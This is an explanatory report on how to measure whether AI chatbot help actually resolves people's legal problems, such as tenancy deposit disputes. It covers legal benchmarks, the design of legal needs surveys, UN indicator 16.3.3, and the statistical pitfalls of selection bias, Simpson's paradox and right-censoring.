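# Measuring whether AI assistance resolves people's real-world problems

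## What it means for help to resolve a problem

Researchers who study AI assistance with real-world problems try to find out whether people who get help from an AI system end up better off than they would have been without it. The systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to questions. People bring them disputes with landlords and employers, debts, symptoms and decisions about money. The research draws on three kinds of work. Developers usually test the models on prepared questions with known answers. Survey researchers have long asked the public which problems they had and how those problems ended. Designers of randomised trials have ways to work out how much of an outcome is due to the help.

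Suppose a tenant in England moves out and the landlord keeps £400 of a £1,175 deposit to repaint a bedroom with a few scuff marks on one wall. (£1,175 is the average deposit according to *What 2025 taught us about deposit disputes* by Bastin (2025), who runs dispute resolution at the Tenancy Deposit Scheme.) According to Citizens Advice's *Getting your tenancy deposit back if you rent privately*, a landlord cannot charge for reasonable wear and tear, or for redecorating a whole room over a few scuffs. The three approved deposit protection schemes also settle disputes free of charge. A chatbot that tells the tenant all this has given a correct answer, but the landlord still has the £400.

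### From an answer to an outcome

The tenant first has to describe the facts, and people without legal training leave out facts that matter. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, had two minutes to read a real Chinese civil case and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the details most important to the dispute, while the others included 68.1% in messages nearly as long. The sample is tiny, and recalling a stranger's case differs from recounting one's own. Real clients may do worse, though. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of models on legal practice tasks, notes that people also conceal facts that hurt them and give their problem the wrong legal name.

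A good adviser would notice missing facts and ask about them. *LexPilot* gave three language models incomplete accounts. The models told the user in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases that facts were missing, and in 34.4% to 41.3% they went straight to predicting the verdict.

The answer can also cite a real rule that does not apply to the person's case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a US federal case against a government department and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A model can correctly cite a 30-day rule, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A similar but smaller error is possible with tenancy deposits. Citizens Advice gives the usual limit for a dispute as three months from moving out. For deposits that a landlord holds under an insured scheme,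 mydeposits' *Tenancy deposit disputes explained* puts the limit at three calendar months minus one day. A tenant who left on 4 April therefore has until midnight on 3 July, and would be a day late if they counted three months to 4 July.

Next the tenant has to understand the answer well enough to act on it. In one test item from *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), a renter faces eviction over a dog that the landlord had earlier allowed. The model replied that verbal consent might waive the "no pets" clause if there was evidence of it. That is sensible advice, but the renter still has to work out that they should find the message in which the landlord agreed and save it today.

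The person must then act within the time limit. Generation Rent's *Flaws in deposit protection cost 1 in 5 private renters* reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 private renters that the campaign group commissioned. In the survey, 22% reported unfair deductions, 4% had used the formal dispute process, and 46% did not know that they could. A chatbot could plausibly do a great deal to help renters who don't know about the process, but less for those who know and hold back. Of the renters who faced unfair deductions and did not dispute them, 36% expected the process to be slow or unfair or thought their evidence was too weak.

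The other party can also affect whether a problem gets resolved. Under the government's rules in *Tenancy deposit protection*, landlord and tenant must both agree to use the deposit scheme's dispute service. If the landlord refuses, the tenant can only go to the small claims court, which usually means paying fees up front. Among renters who let an unfair deduction stand, 26% told Generation Rent that the landlord had threatened a larger claim, refused adjudication or never protected the deposit.

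If both sides agree to adjudication, the adjudicator decides on the evidence they send in, and the decision is final. A tenant who is legally in the right but has no photographs can therefore lose permanently. Winning can also take months. One tenant in the focus groups for Generation Rent's *One in four renters struggles to retrieve full deposit after tenancy* got the money back after about four months. In the accompanying survey of Generation Rent's supporters, only 15 of 35 tenants in a dispute received the undisputed part of their deposit while they waited. A tenant who wins in court still doesn't have the money if the landlord ignores the judgment.

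### Five measures that come apart

Studies of AI help report success at different points along this path, often under similar names. For the tenant they would look like this:

| Measure | In the tenant's case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | The chatbot says that scuffs are wear and tear and that the scheme will hear a dispute | The tenant left out a hole in the wall, or never acts |
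| Satisfied user | The tenant rates the conversation five out of five | The landlord has not replied yet |
| Action taken | The tenant files a dispute by 3 July | The landlord refuses the process, or the evidence is thin |
| Resolved problem | The dispute is over | The tenant may have lost |
| Favourable outcome | The tenant gets back some or all of the £400 | The landlord might have paid anyway |

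Satisfaction is the easiest of the five to collect, but it is weak evidence about the others. *Objection Overruled!* found that laypeople could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. But people in a dispute cannot easily check whether the advice they prefer is right.

Counting actions has a different weakness, because official records include only the people who acted. Bastin counts 46,950 formal adjudications in the year to March 2025, 1% of all protected deposits, and concludes that the other 99% of tenancies ended without the need for a dispute. But those deposits include millions for tenancies that did not end that year. The same caseload is about 3% of the 1.56 million deposits that entered protection in 2021–22, a figure Generation Rent uses, and that is close to the 4% in the renters' survey. However, 19% of the renters in that survey had accepted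 deductions they thought unreasonable, and none of them would appear in a scheme's records.

A problem is resolved when it is over for the person who had it, whether or not the result was good or fair, so resolution and favourable outcome need separate questions. Legal needs surveys, which ask a sample of the public about everyday problems with a legal side, already do this. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Strengthening Access to Civil Justice with Legal Needs Surveys* (2018) lists how the dispute ended and whether the respondent thought the outcome fair as separate core questions. It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is over. The OECD's *Legal Needs Surveys and Access to Justice* separates problems that no longer exist from those on which everyone has stopped acting, and warns that respondents sometimes call a problem concluded and later say they are putting up with it permanently.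 A tenant who writes off the £400 falls between these categories, and researchers have to decide how to classify such people before they see the data.

"Resolution" can also refer to the quality of a model's work. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models interview simulated clients, and a "Resolution" score grades how well each model's final memo handles the facts and the legal issues. Because the clients are simulated, the score does not measure whether a real person's problem ended.

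### What a benchmark score measures

Benchmark accuracy is the share of prepared test questions that a model answers correctly, with no real user involved. Experts write or select the questions and set the correct answers. LEXam, a legal benchmark, takes its questions from law school exams.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that a model's scores on legal exam questions cannot support claims about people without lawyers. Somebody with legal training has already put the facts in each question in order, cut the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached, which is much of what a lawyer does. The scores are therefore an upper bound on performance, while access to justice depends on a lower bound, which is how well the model performs on accounts written by untrained people. In an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues, which Lou and Shin cite,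 retired judges compared claims drafted from the same facts without knowing who had written them, and rated the laypeople's lower than the lawyers'. Lou and Shin add that better models could widen the gap between represented and unrepresented people, because the gains from stronger reasoning go first to users who can supply a well-formed question.

The paper's own experiment is preliminary. It added either typing errors or filler sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But the three models were small and are now old, and the typing errors, which appeared in every second word, were more frequent than most people make.

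Newer benchmarks give better evidence for the same argument. *LexPilot* used 432 Chinese judgments to create complete and incomplete versions of the same consultation, and tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5. Even when a model could question a simulated client about the missing facts, its verdict predictions were on average 23.84% worse, in relative terms, than when it had the full account. In *DLawBench*, the best model, GPT-5.5, gathered 83.7% of the annotated facts but asked only 57.6% of the questions that legal experts thought necessary, and scored 0.562 on legal reasoning. Models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, who need guidance most.

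These tests weaken Lou and Shin's claim that every legal benchmark they know of uses input prepared by lawyers, but their larger objection still holds. A simulated client never misreads the answer, puts off the form until July or gets a threatening text from the landlord. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that benchmarks show what a system could do in idealised conditions, usually in a single exchange, and are a poor guide to what a person and the system achieve together. These two results can differ sharply, as in a medical trial (covered under health problems) where people using a model did worse than the model alone.

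### What would have happened without the help

Suppose the tenant follows the chatbot's advice and the landlord returns the £400. The landlord might have paid after any complaint, even one made without the chatbot's advice. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the help. Nobody can observe it for a single tenant, who either had the help or did not, so researchers estimate it by comparing groups.

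Comparing people who used help with people who did not is misleading because the two groups differ in other ways, a problem called selection bias. Generation Rent cites figures from one scheme showing that 77% of tenants who dispute a deduction get some of the money back, and concludes that renters who are put off disputing are losing out. Many probably are, but tenants with good photographs are presumably more likely to file, so those who did not file might have won less often. Selection bias can also make people who sought help look worse off, which a later section covers.

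Random assignment removes the problem, but researchers can randomize only who is offered an AI assistant. They cannot make people use it or stop others from opening a chatbot on their own. This leaves two effects to estimate. The offer effect, which trial statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between everyone offered help and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The use effect, or complier average causal effect, is the effect on people who used the help only because of the offer.

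In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people with a problem are offered an AI assistant and 1,000 are not. In the first group, 40% use an assistant, as do 10% of the second. Six months later, the problem is over for 52% of the first group and 49% of the second. The effect of the offer is 52 − 49 = 3 percentage points, or 30 extra resolved problems per 1,000 offers.

To get the use effect, we can divide each group into three types of people. About 100 in every 1,000 would use an assistant with or without the offer, about 600 would not use one either way, and the remaining 300 would use one only if they got the offer. If the offer matters only by getting people to use the assistant, it changes nothing for the 100 or the 600, so all 30 extra resolutions come from the 300. The use effect is therefore 30 / 300, or 3 / 0.30 = 10 percentage points.

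The following breakdown, with invented rates for each type, fits those totals:

| Type of person | Number per 1,000 | Resolved without offer | Resolved with offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an assistant regardless | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Uses one only if offered | 300 | 150 (50%) | 180 (60%) |
| Never uses one | 600 | 270 (45%) | 270 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 (49%) | 520 (52%) |

Selection bias would inflate the estimated effect in this example. Within the group that got the offer, 250 of the 400 users resolved their problem (62.5%), against 45% of the non-users. A researcher who compared them would report a gain of 17.5 points, but the assistant raised the rate by 10 points among people who used it because of the offer.

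Dividing by 0.30 rests on several assumptions. Researchers have to assign the offer at random, so that both groups contain the same mix of people. The offer has to substantially change how many people use an assistant, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error. It also must not put anyone off, because the three types no longer cover everybody if some people would have used a chatbot on their own but refuse one that a researcher suggests.

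In the deposit case, the assumption most likely to fail is that the offer affects outcomes only by getting people to use the assistant. Renters could also learn from an invitation to "get help with your deposit dispute" that deposit disputes exist, which 46% of renters did not know. Some would then go straight to the scheme without using the assistant. Their successes would still count towards the 30, so the 10 points would overstate the assistant's effect. One remedy is to send the comparison group the same information without offering the assistant. When the assumption holds, the random offer is what statisticians call an instrumental variable, something that changes who uses AI but affects the outcome in no other way.

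The calculation also assumes that one person's use of an assistant doesn't affect other people's results. If assistants doubled the number of disputes and adjudicators took twice as long, tenants in the comparison group would wait longer too, so the difference between the groups would not reflect this harm.

A housing charity thinking of sending the offer to every tenant on its books would need the 3-point figure, because most recipients will ignore the offer. The 10-point figure is more useful for judging the assistant itself, but it describes only the 300 people whom the offer persuaded to use the assistant. The 600 who never used it might have gained more or less. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points for the offer effect and from about −5 to 25 for the use effect, so these results could not rule out that the assistant made no difference.

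## How legal needs surveys count problems and their resolution

Legal needs surveys can count problems that never reach official records. Researchers have run them since the 1930s, but much of the current method comes from *Paths to Justice* (1999), in which the British legal scholar Hazel Genn reported on interviews with 4,125 people in England and Wales. Genn counted justiciable problems, meaning problems that raise legal issues whether or not the person sees them as legal or takes legal action. According to the OECD, researchers in more than 30 jurisdictions had carried out over 55 national surveys with at least 1,000 respondents each by the end of 2017. HiiL, a justice research institute in The Hague, ran ten of them, in countries from the Netherlands to Mali. The World Justice Project, a US-based organisation that studies the rule of law, surveys about 1,000 people in each of more than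 100 countries with a shorter set of questions.

These surveys asked about different problems in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. In 2016 the OECD and the Open Society Justice Initiative began work on common guidance, which they published with a model questionnaire in 2019.

American surveys developed largely apart from the others. Most cover a single state and ask about households, not individuals. The best-known national study comes from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid for poor Americans. Its *Justice Gap* report (2022) found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them.

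The United Nations took longer to adopt the method. Its Sustainable Development Goals for 2030 include equal access to justice. In 2015 the UN chose to track this only through crime reporting and pretrial detention, because civil problems seemed too complex and too common to measure, according to AfricLaw's *On Indicator 16.3.3 of SDG 16.3* (2021). It added indicator 16.3.3, which covers civil problems, in March 2020.

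England and Wales had two large legal needs surveys in 2023. Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023*, report on the government's survey, which included 10,324 interviews. These took place from March to August, according to the Ministry of Justice's one-page summary, *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023*. The Legal Services Board, which oversees lawyers' regulators, surveyed 17,668 people online and 500 offline from October to December, as described in its *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales*. In Australia, Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues (2023) cover the state of Victoria in *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Volume 1*. The only national Australian survey on the OECD's list dates from 2008 and had 20,716 respondents.

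### Finding the problems

An interviewer has to identify people's legal problems without describing them as legal. In the OECD's model questionnaire, the interviewer introduces a list of "problems and disputes that people commonly experience in everyday life" and reads out 12 categories with examples, such as unpaid wages or a landlord who neglects repairs. The tenant who lost £400 of a deposit would answer yes to the housing category.

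People report fewer problems when a survey calls them "legal". In an experiment that the OECD describes, researchers randomly varied whether a survey's introduction included the word. When it referred to "legal problems or disputes", 50.8% of people reported at least one, compared with 62.6% when "legal" was left out. A sponsor with a legal-sounding name can have a similar effect. In the government's 2023 survey, Ames and colleagues found that only 11% of people with a problem had thought of it as legal at the outset.

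Many surveys have followed Genn in asking only about problems that were "difficult to solve", to exclude trivial ones. The OECD advises against this, because it can cut reporting by around 30% and because difficulty depends on the person as well as the problem. Someone with good advice may find a dispute easy and not report it. This would especially harm a study of AI help, because the data would omit disputes that a chatbot made easy.

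The interviewer also has to set a reference period. The OECD recommends two years, counting older problems that continued into that period. Longer periods catch more problems, but each extra year adds fewer because people forget. They forget consumer disputes sooner than injuries, and injuries sooner than divorces. In a 2006 Hong Kong survey, 19% of people reported a problem in the past year, 32% in the past five years and 40% in their whole lives.

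The share of people found to have legal problems depends heavily on the questions a survey asks. Ames and colleagues found that 50% of adults had a problem in the previous 18 months, while the Legal Services Board's *Two in three people have legal problems* reports 66% for the previous four years. The Board's survey also counted wills and probate, which the 50% figure leaves out.

### Choosing a problem to follow up

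The interviewer next asks how many problems of each kind the person had and how serious each one was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two examples, one trivial and one very serious, help people place their own problems on the scale.

There is usually time for detailed questions about only one or two problems per person, and how researchers choose them affects the resolution rate. Genn's interviewers asked about the second most recent problem in a category, because it had had longer to end. A 2012 survey of 2,858 people in Macedonia used the same rule, and still only 38.6% of problems had concluded. The OECD warns that choosing only finished problems would leave out the hardest ones, and that choosing each person's most serious problem would mix grave disputes with trivial ones from people who had nothing worse. It recommends choosing at random among problems above a seriousness threshold, which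 its questionnaire sets at 3 out of 10.

Choosing a problem at random still leaves an imbalance. A person with one eligible problem is certain to be asked about it, but if a person has five, each problem has only a one in five chance of being chosen. To describe problems rather than people, analysts must weight the second person's answer five times as heavily, and such large weights make the results less precise. The imbalance is common. In the survey by Ames and colleagues, 52% of people with a problem had problems in more than one category.

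### Help and process

The model questionnaire distinguishes between information from the media, which includes "a website or 'app'", and help from people or organisations. Help from the other side in the dispute does not count. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) similarly recommends asking about a wide range of sources, including family and community, and about people's own confidence and skills.

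These categories have no clear place for chatbots. Ames and colleagues report that 20% of people with a problem turned to family or friends, 14% to websites other than the government's, 13% to GOV.UK and 12% to the other side. Their summary has no figure for AI, although the interviews began a few months after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who used it was probably counted as a website user, like someone who read a page on a charity's site. The next section covers a UK survey of chatbot users that gives more detail, and a later section covers how to add AI questions to a survey.

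In an online experiment that the OECD cites, people reported mediation around four times as often when researchers asked about it separately as when it was one item in a list. Likewise, many chatbot users will probably miss "AI chatbot" if it is the ninth item on a list of sources.

After the questions about help, the interviewer asks whether anyone took the problem to a court, an ombudsman, a mediator, the police or a community leader. The interviewer also asks who started the process, because a tenant whose landlord sues ends up in court without choosing to.

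### Whether it is over, and how it ended

The model status question, "Is [the problem] ongoing or done with?", has four possible answers: the problem is ongoing, it is too early to say, it is done with because it has been resolved, or it is done with because everybody has permanently given up trying to resolve it, even though it persists.

If the problem is done with, the interviewer asks what brought about the outcome. The OECD lists ten possibilities, including mediation and moving away from the problem. The main ones would look like this for the tenant:

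| Status or ending | In the deposit case | Over for the tenant? | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing | The adjudicator is considering the evidence | No | Not yet known |
| Too early to say | The tenant emailed the landlord yesterday | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Decision | The adjudicator rules | Yes | Anything from nothing to £400 |
| Agreement | They split the disputed sum | Yes | £200 |
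| Other party acts alone | The landlord pays after one email | Yes | £400 |
| Person acts alone | The tenant tells the landlord to keep the money | Yes | Nothing |
| Sorted itself out | A refund that was only late arrives | Yes | £400 |
| Giving up | The tenant still wants the money but has stopped trying | No, though done with | Nothing |

The last two columns vary separately, so surveys need a variable for each. A questionnaire with only "concluded" and "ongoing" as answers would misclassify the tenant who gives up.

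The interviewer then asks whether the outcome was "basically fair to everybody concerned" and whether the process was, regardless of the outcome. Whether an outcome is fair is a separate question from whether it favours the respondent. A tenant who put a hole in the wall may lose the £400 and think that fair, while one who settled for £200 may feel cheated. Of the earlier surveys that the OECD reviewed, 36 asked whether the outcome was fair or satisfactory, but only 16 asked whether it favoured the respondent. Researchers who want to know whether AI help gets people what they are owed should ask both questions.

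HiiL's surveys are much more detailed, with 19 questions on the quality of the process and 23 on the quality of the outcome. They cover, for example, whether people felt heard and whether the outcome repaired the harm.

### What it cost

The model questionnaire has a list of expenses: lawyers and advisers, court fees, travel, evidence, childcare, bribes and pay lost from time off work. Asking about each separately probably gives a better total than asking for one figure, because people have to recall the items anyway. HiiL also asks about hours spent, including time in queues, and about stress and humiliation.

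A separate question covers harm from the problem itself, including ill-health, stress, damaged family relationships, loss of a job and having to move home. A 2004 survey in England and Wales included 23 follow-up questions on matters such as lost income and use of medical services, which researchers used to estimate a cost to individuals and public services of around US$5 billion a year. A 2014 Canadian estimate put the cost to public services alone at about $800 million. These totals don't show how much a better adviser would have saved, but a trial of AI assistance could use the same questions to measure lost wages and illness as well as wins and losses.

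The last questions are about the months in which the problem began and ended. Analysts can use these dates to estimate how long problems last without excluding those that are still ongoing.

### What the surveys find

Ames and colleagues followed up one problem for each of 4,988 people. At the time of the interview, 47% of the problems were resolved, 17% had concluded without being resolved, and 31% were ongoing or too recent to say. The other 5% of people did not know or did not answer. The first two figures add up to a conclusion rate of 64%, but that includes people who still had the problem and had stopped trying to fix it, so 47% is the better resolution rate.

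Of the resolved problems, 36% ended all or mostly in the respondent's favour, 12% somewhat in their favour, 7% evenly and 24% in nobody's favour. Since 47% of people with a problem had resolved it by the interview, about 23% (0.47 × 0.48) had resolved it at least somewhat in their own favour. The same survey can therefore support a "success rate" of 64%, 47% or 23%.

The endings were mostly informal. Among people whose problem had concluded, 22% were putting up with it, 20% said one side had acted alone to sort it out, 19% had reached an agreement and 16% said it had sorted itself out. Only 3% reported a decision by a court, tribunal or other independent party, so a researcher who measured AI help through court judgments would miss nearly all of these outcomes.

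The answers also suggest that people use "resolved" loosely. About 27% of the concluded problems were unresolved (17 out of 64), and 60% of the people with those problems said they were putting up with them. These people account for about 16 of the 22 percentage points. The remaining 6 points must come from people who had called their problem resolved, so around 8% of them also said they were putting up with it.

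Problems differ in how long they take. Only 39% of relationship breakdown problems and 51% of problems with neighbours had concluded, compared with 64% of all problems. If an AI service attracted more people with family disputes one year, its users' resolution rate could fall even if its advice had improved.

The largest sample on fairness comes from an earlier round of the Legal Services Board's survey, which had more than 28,000 responses. The New Law Journal's *Call for more public education on legal issues* (2020) reports that 66% of respondents who sought professional legal advice felt they had achieved a fair outcome, compared with 53% of those who did not. Selection bias, discussed in the next section, could explain some or all of the 13-point gap.

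Ames and colleagues directly asked 1,963 people who had contacted an adviser whether it had helped. Of these, 51% said the adviser had helped to resolve or reduce the problem, 34% said it had made no difference and 3% said it had made things worse. A larger share, 64%, were satisfied with the advice. The 51% figure still depends on people's guesses about what would have happened without the adviser. The OECD accepts that legal needs surveys are poorly suited to isolating the effect of a particular service, and recommends experiments for that.

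### The rule for unmet legal need

The 92% in the *Justice Gap* report is a measure of unmet need, and such measures depend on a rule. In the OECD's definition, a person has a legal need when they lack the knowledge, confidence or skill to deal with a problem properly and so require legal support. The need is unmet if suitable support was not available and the problem went badly handled as a result. Surveys cannot observe this directly, so the guide offers a rule that approximates it:

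1. Trivial problems involve no legal need.
2. The most serious problems always involve one, and it is unmet if the person did not get expert help.
3. A problem of moderate seriousness involves no need if the person understood their rights, felt confident and thought the process fair. Otherwise there is a need, and it is unmet if the person did not get the expert help they required.

The guide also draws on the start and end dates, so that analysts can take account of how long a problem lasted. Leaving duration aside, take 100 invented problems:

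| Type of problem | Problems | Legal need | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate; person informed, confident and fairly treated | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate; at least one of these missing | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Most serious | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 22 |

Legal need went unmet in 22% of all problems, but in 55% of the problems that involved a need (22 out of 40). A report that gives only one of these figures should state which denominator it uses.

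Other researchers have defined unmet need differently. In Argentina in 2016, researchers counted a need as unmet if people felt unable to solve the problem themselves and were dissatisfied with the help they got or, if they got none, with the outcome. The broadest of several definitions in a 2012 Colombian study counted every case as unmet unless the parties had complied with a judgment, so even an amicable settlement would count as an unmet need. The Legal Services Board put unmet need in England and Wales at 32%. That figure and the American 92% are based on different populations and different definitions, so they do not show how much worse off Americans are.

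Unmet need is also a poor measure of outcomes. Under the OECD's rule, a tenant who didn't know their rights, asked nobody for help and got their £400 back by luck has an unmet need, while a confident tenant who lost in a process they thought fair does not.

The rule also handles AI help poorly. The questionnaire counts expert help only from people or organisations, and the calculation ignores the answer about websites and apps. A tenant who relied entirely on a chatbot would usually be counted as having had no expert help, however good the advice was. The chatbot could reduce measured need only by making the tenant feel better informed, more confident or more fairly treated, all of which are self-reported. The OECD itself calls people's claims to know their rights a poor substitute for testing that knowledge. A chatbot that left people confident but misinformed could therefore appear to reduce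 unmet need.

### Indicator 16.3.3

The UN's indicator needs only four questions, which a statistics office can add to any household survey. They ask whether the person had a dispute in the past two years, what the most recent one was, whether they used a dispute resolution mechanism, and why not if they did not. Mechanisms include courts, lawyers, the police, government agencies and community or religious leaders. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) gives the calculation:

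Indicator 16.3.3 = 100 × people who used a mechanism ÷ (people who had a dispute − people who did not need a mechanism)

The last group, the "voluntarily self-excluded", had a simple dispute or settled it directly with the other side. The denominator still includes people who stayed away because of cost, distance, distrust or ignorance.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 adults had a dispute. Of these, 120 used a dispute resolution mechanism, 180 settled directly or did not need one, and 100 needed one but were put off. The indicator leaves out the 180, so it is 100 × 120 ÷ (400 − 180) = 54.5%. Dividing by all 400 would give only 30%. If 40 of the 120 went to court, 50 to a government agency and 30 to a community leader, the figures by type are 18.2%, 22.7% and 13.6%. The United Nations' short definition describes the indicator as a percentage of everyone who had a dispute, and the subtraction appears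 only in the method of calculation, so figures from different countries may not be comparable if they used different denominators.

The indicator measures whether people accessed a dispute resolution mechanism but not the outcome, so it counts a tenant who went to adjudication and lost on every claim as a success.

The indicator can also rise or fall when people get better at settling disputes. For example, an AI assistant might help 50 more people settle directly and fairly with the other side. If they come from the 100 who were put off, the indicator rises to 120 ÷ (400 − 230) = 70.6%, even though no more people have used a mechanism. If they come from the 120 who would otherwise have used one, it falls to 70 ÷ (400 − 230) = 41.2%.

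## Why people who sought help can look worse off in surveys

In legal needs surveys, people who got help can report different outcomes from people who did not, even if the help had no effect. The Legal Services Board's survey found that 66% of people who took professional advice reported a fair outcome, against 53% of those who did not. Suppose 75% of the people who took advice had a strong case, against 50% of the others, and that strong cases end fairly 79% of the time and weak ones 27%, with or without advice. The advised group would then report 0.75 × 79 + 0.25 × 27 = 66% fair outcomes, and the other group 0.5 × 79 + 0.5 × 27 = 53%, as in the survey. Lawyers could create such a difference in the share of strong cases by turning away hopeless ones.

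Surveys can also make help look less effective than it is, because people tend to seek it when a problem is bad. An American Bar Foundation review of 30 years of surveys found that people with more serious problems were more likely to seek help, and to seek it from legal professionals. *Paths to Justice*, an earlier review by Pleasence, Balmer and Sandefur (2013), also found that people were more likely to seek advice as the value and seriousness of the problem rose.

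### How useful help can look harmful

Suppose that help raises the share of serious problems that people resolve from 30% to 40%, and the share of minor ones from 70% to 75%. Help therefore benefits both groups. But 80% of the people who got help had a serious problem, compared with 20% of those who did not. With 1,000 people in each group, the results look like this:

| Type of problem | People helped | Resolved | People not helped | Resolved |
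|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Minor | 200 | 150 (75%) | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 (47%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that help cut the resolution rate by 15 percentage points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Without help, the 1,000 people who got it would have resolved 240 of their 800 serious problems (30%) and 140 of their 200 minor ones (70%), or 38% overall. Help raised that to 47%, a gain of 9 points. But their rate without help would have been 24 points below the other group's 62%, because their problems were harder. The crude comparison combines the 9-point gain with the 24-point gap, so the people who got help look 15 points worse off.

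### What statistical adjustment can repair

If the survey recorded seriousness correctly, the analyst can compare people who got help with people who didn't at each level of seriousness, then average the two gains. Half of the 2,000 people had a serious problem, so the adjusted rates are 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 75 = 57.5% with help and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50% without. The 7.5-point difference is the average gain if everyone got help rather than nobody. Regression makes a similar adjustment for many characteristics at once.

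Past surveys suggest which characteristics to include. According to Pleasence and colleagues, women and older people are more likely to seek advice. People most often get it for family breakdown, injuries, employment and homes they own, and least often for consumer problems. Use of lawyers generally rises with income, although the most recent findings they review suggest it is also higher among people with the lowest incomes. The American Bar Foundation reports that less confident people are less likely to get professional help.

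Adjustment works only as well as the measurements that go into it. Seriousness is usually a single rating from 1 to 10, and the OECD's *Framework for Conducting Legal Needs Surveys* notes that nobody has tested the measurement properties of these scales in legal needs surveys. Suppose the ratings put one problem in five into the wrong category. Of the helped people, 680 would then have a "serious" problem on paper, but for 40 of them it would really be minor. Among people without help, 320 would have a "serious" problem on paper, and for half of them it would really be minor. The helped people would still have worse problems than the people the analyst compared them with, and help would still look harmful:

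| Analysis | Resolved with help | Resolved without help | Apparent effect of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 47% | 62% | −15 points |
| Adjusted, with one problem in five in the wrong category | 49.8% | 58.8% | −9 points |
| Adjusted, with every problem in the right category | 57.5% | 50% | +7.5 points |

The adjustment moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves it well short of the true value, and the analyst could not tell this from the survey data.

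Another difficulty is that people usually rate a problem's seriousness afterwards, when they know how it turned out. A tenant whose adviser stopped an eviction within a week might rate it 4 out of 10, while a tenant who lost the home would rate it 9. Among people who got help, the problems rated "serious" would then be disproportionately those that ended badly.

Surveys rarely record some differences, such as whether the tenant had dated photographs or whether the landlord was likely to give in after one letter. Analysts can still work out how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain a result. In the example based on the Legal Services Board's figures, the share of strong cases would have to differ by 25 percentage points between the groups, which is large but not absurd. Adjustment also fails when nobody in one group resembles the people in the other, for instance if everyone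 facing eviction got help.

Analysts can also adjust for too much. If a tenant calls a housing charity on a chatbot's advice and the charity gets the tenant's money back, the call is part of the chatbot's effect. Comparing only people who used the same number of other sources would remove that part.

For these reasons, Pleasence and colleagues doubted that surveys could deliver conclusive findings on the impact of advice, although some of the officials they consulted in six English-speaking jurisdictions wanted such findings. The OECD's *Access to Justice and Legal Needs Surveys* describes surveys as better suited to showing what impact people think a legal service had.

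### Problems that are still open

Help can also look bad because of when people get it. Someone whose dispute ends in three days rarely has time to see an adviser, so quickly resolved disputes are more common among people without help. Longer disputes give people more chances to seek help, and are less likely to be over when those people are surveyed.

Because chatbot use has grown quickly, people in a survey of the past two years whose disputes began recently are more likely to have asked a chatbot than people with older disputes. Their disputes have also had less time to end, which statisticians call right-censoring. Suppose 30% of disputes are over after six months and 60% after 18 months, whether or not people use a chatbot. If 70% of users' disputes are six months old and 30% are 18 months old, 39% of them will be over. If those shares are reversed for non-users, 51% of their disputes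 will be over. Chatbot use would then appear to lower the resolution rate by 12 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

Analysts can use the start and end dates that surveys collect to make a fairer comparison, such as the share of disputes that ended within six months of starting. They would leave out disputes that began less than six months before the interview. Slower problems need a longer period. The American Bar Foundation found that most civil problems end within 12 or 24 months but some, such as those over government benefits, take longer. It recommends asking about the past 36 months, which also includes more of the people who eventually gave up.

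Open disputes also make it harder to separate people who sought help from those who didn't, since someone counted as unhelped in March may see a solicitor in April. The OECD points out that information about people's actions is complete only once a problem has ended, so treating open problems as finished understates how many people seek help.

### Forgetting and misdating

The Hong Kong survey mentioned earlier gives an idea of how much people forget. In it, 19% of people recalled a problem in the past year and 32% recalled one in the past five. If each year's 19% had been chosen at random, 65% would have had at least one problem over five years (1 − 0.81⁵). That is an upper limit, because the same people have problems repeatedly, but forgetting probably explains some of the gap between 32% and 65%.

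*Failure to recall* (Pleasence, Balmer and Tam, 2009) found that gaps in people's memories of civil justice problems in England and Wales are a useful guide to how severe different types of problem are. These gaps can also improve estimates of how common problems are. If people report 100 consumer disputes from the past six months but only 60 from the six months before that, and nothing else changed, they have probably forgotten roughly 40 of the earlier ones.

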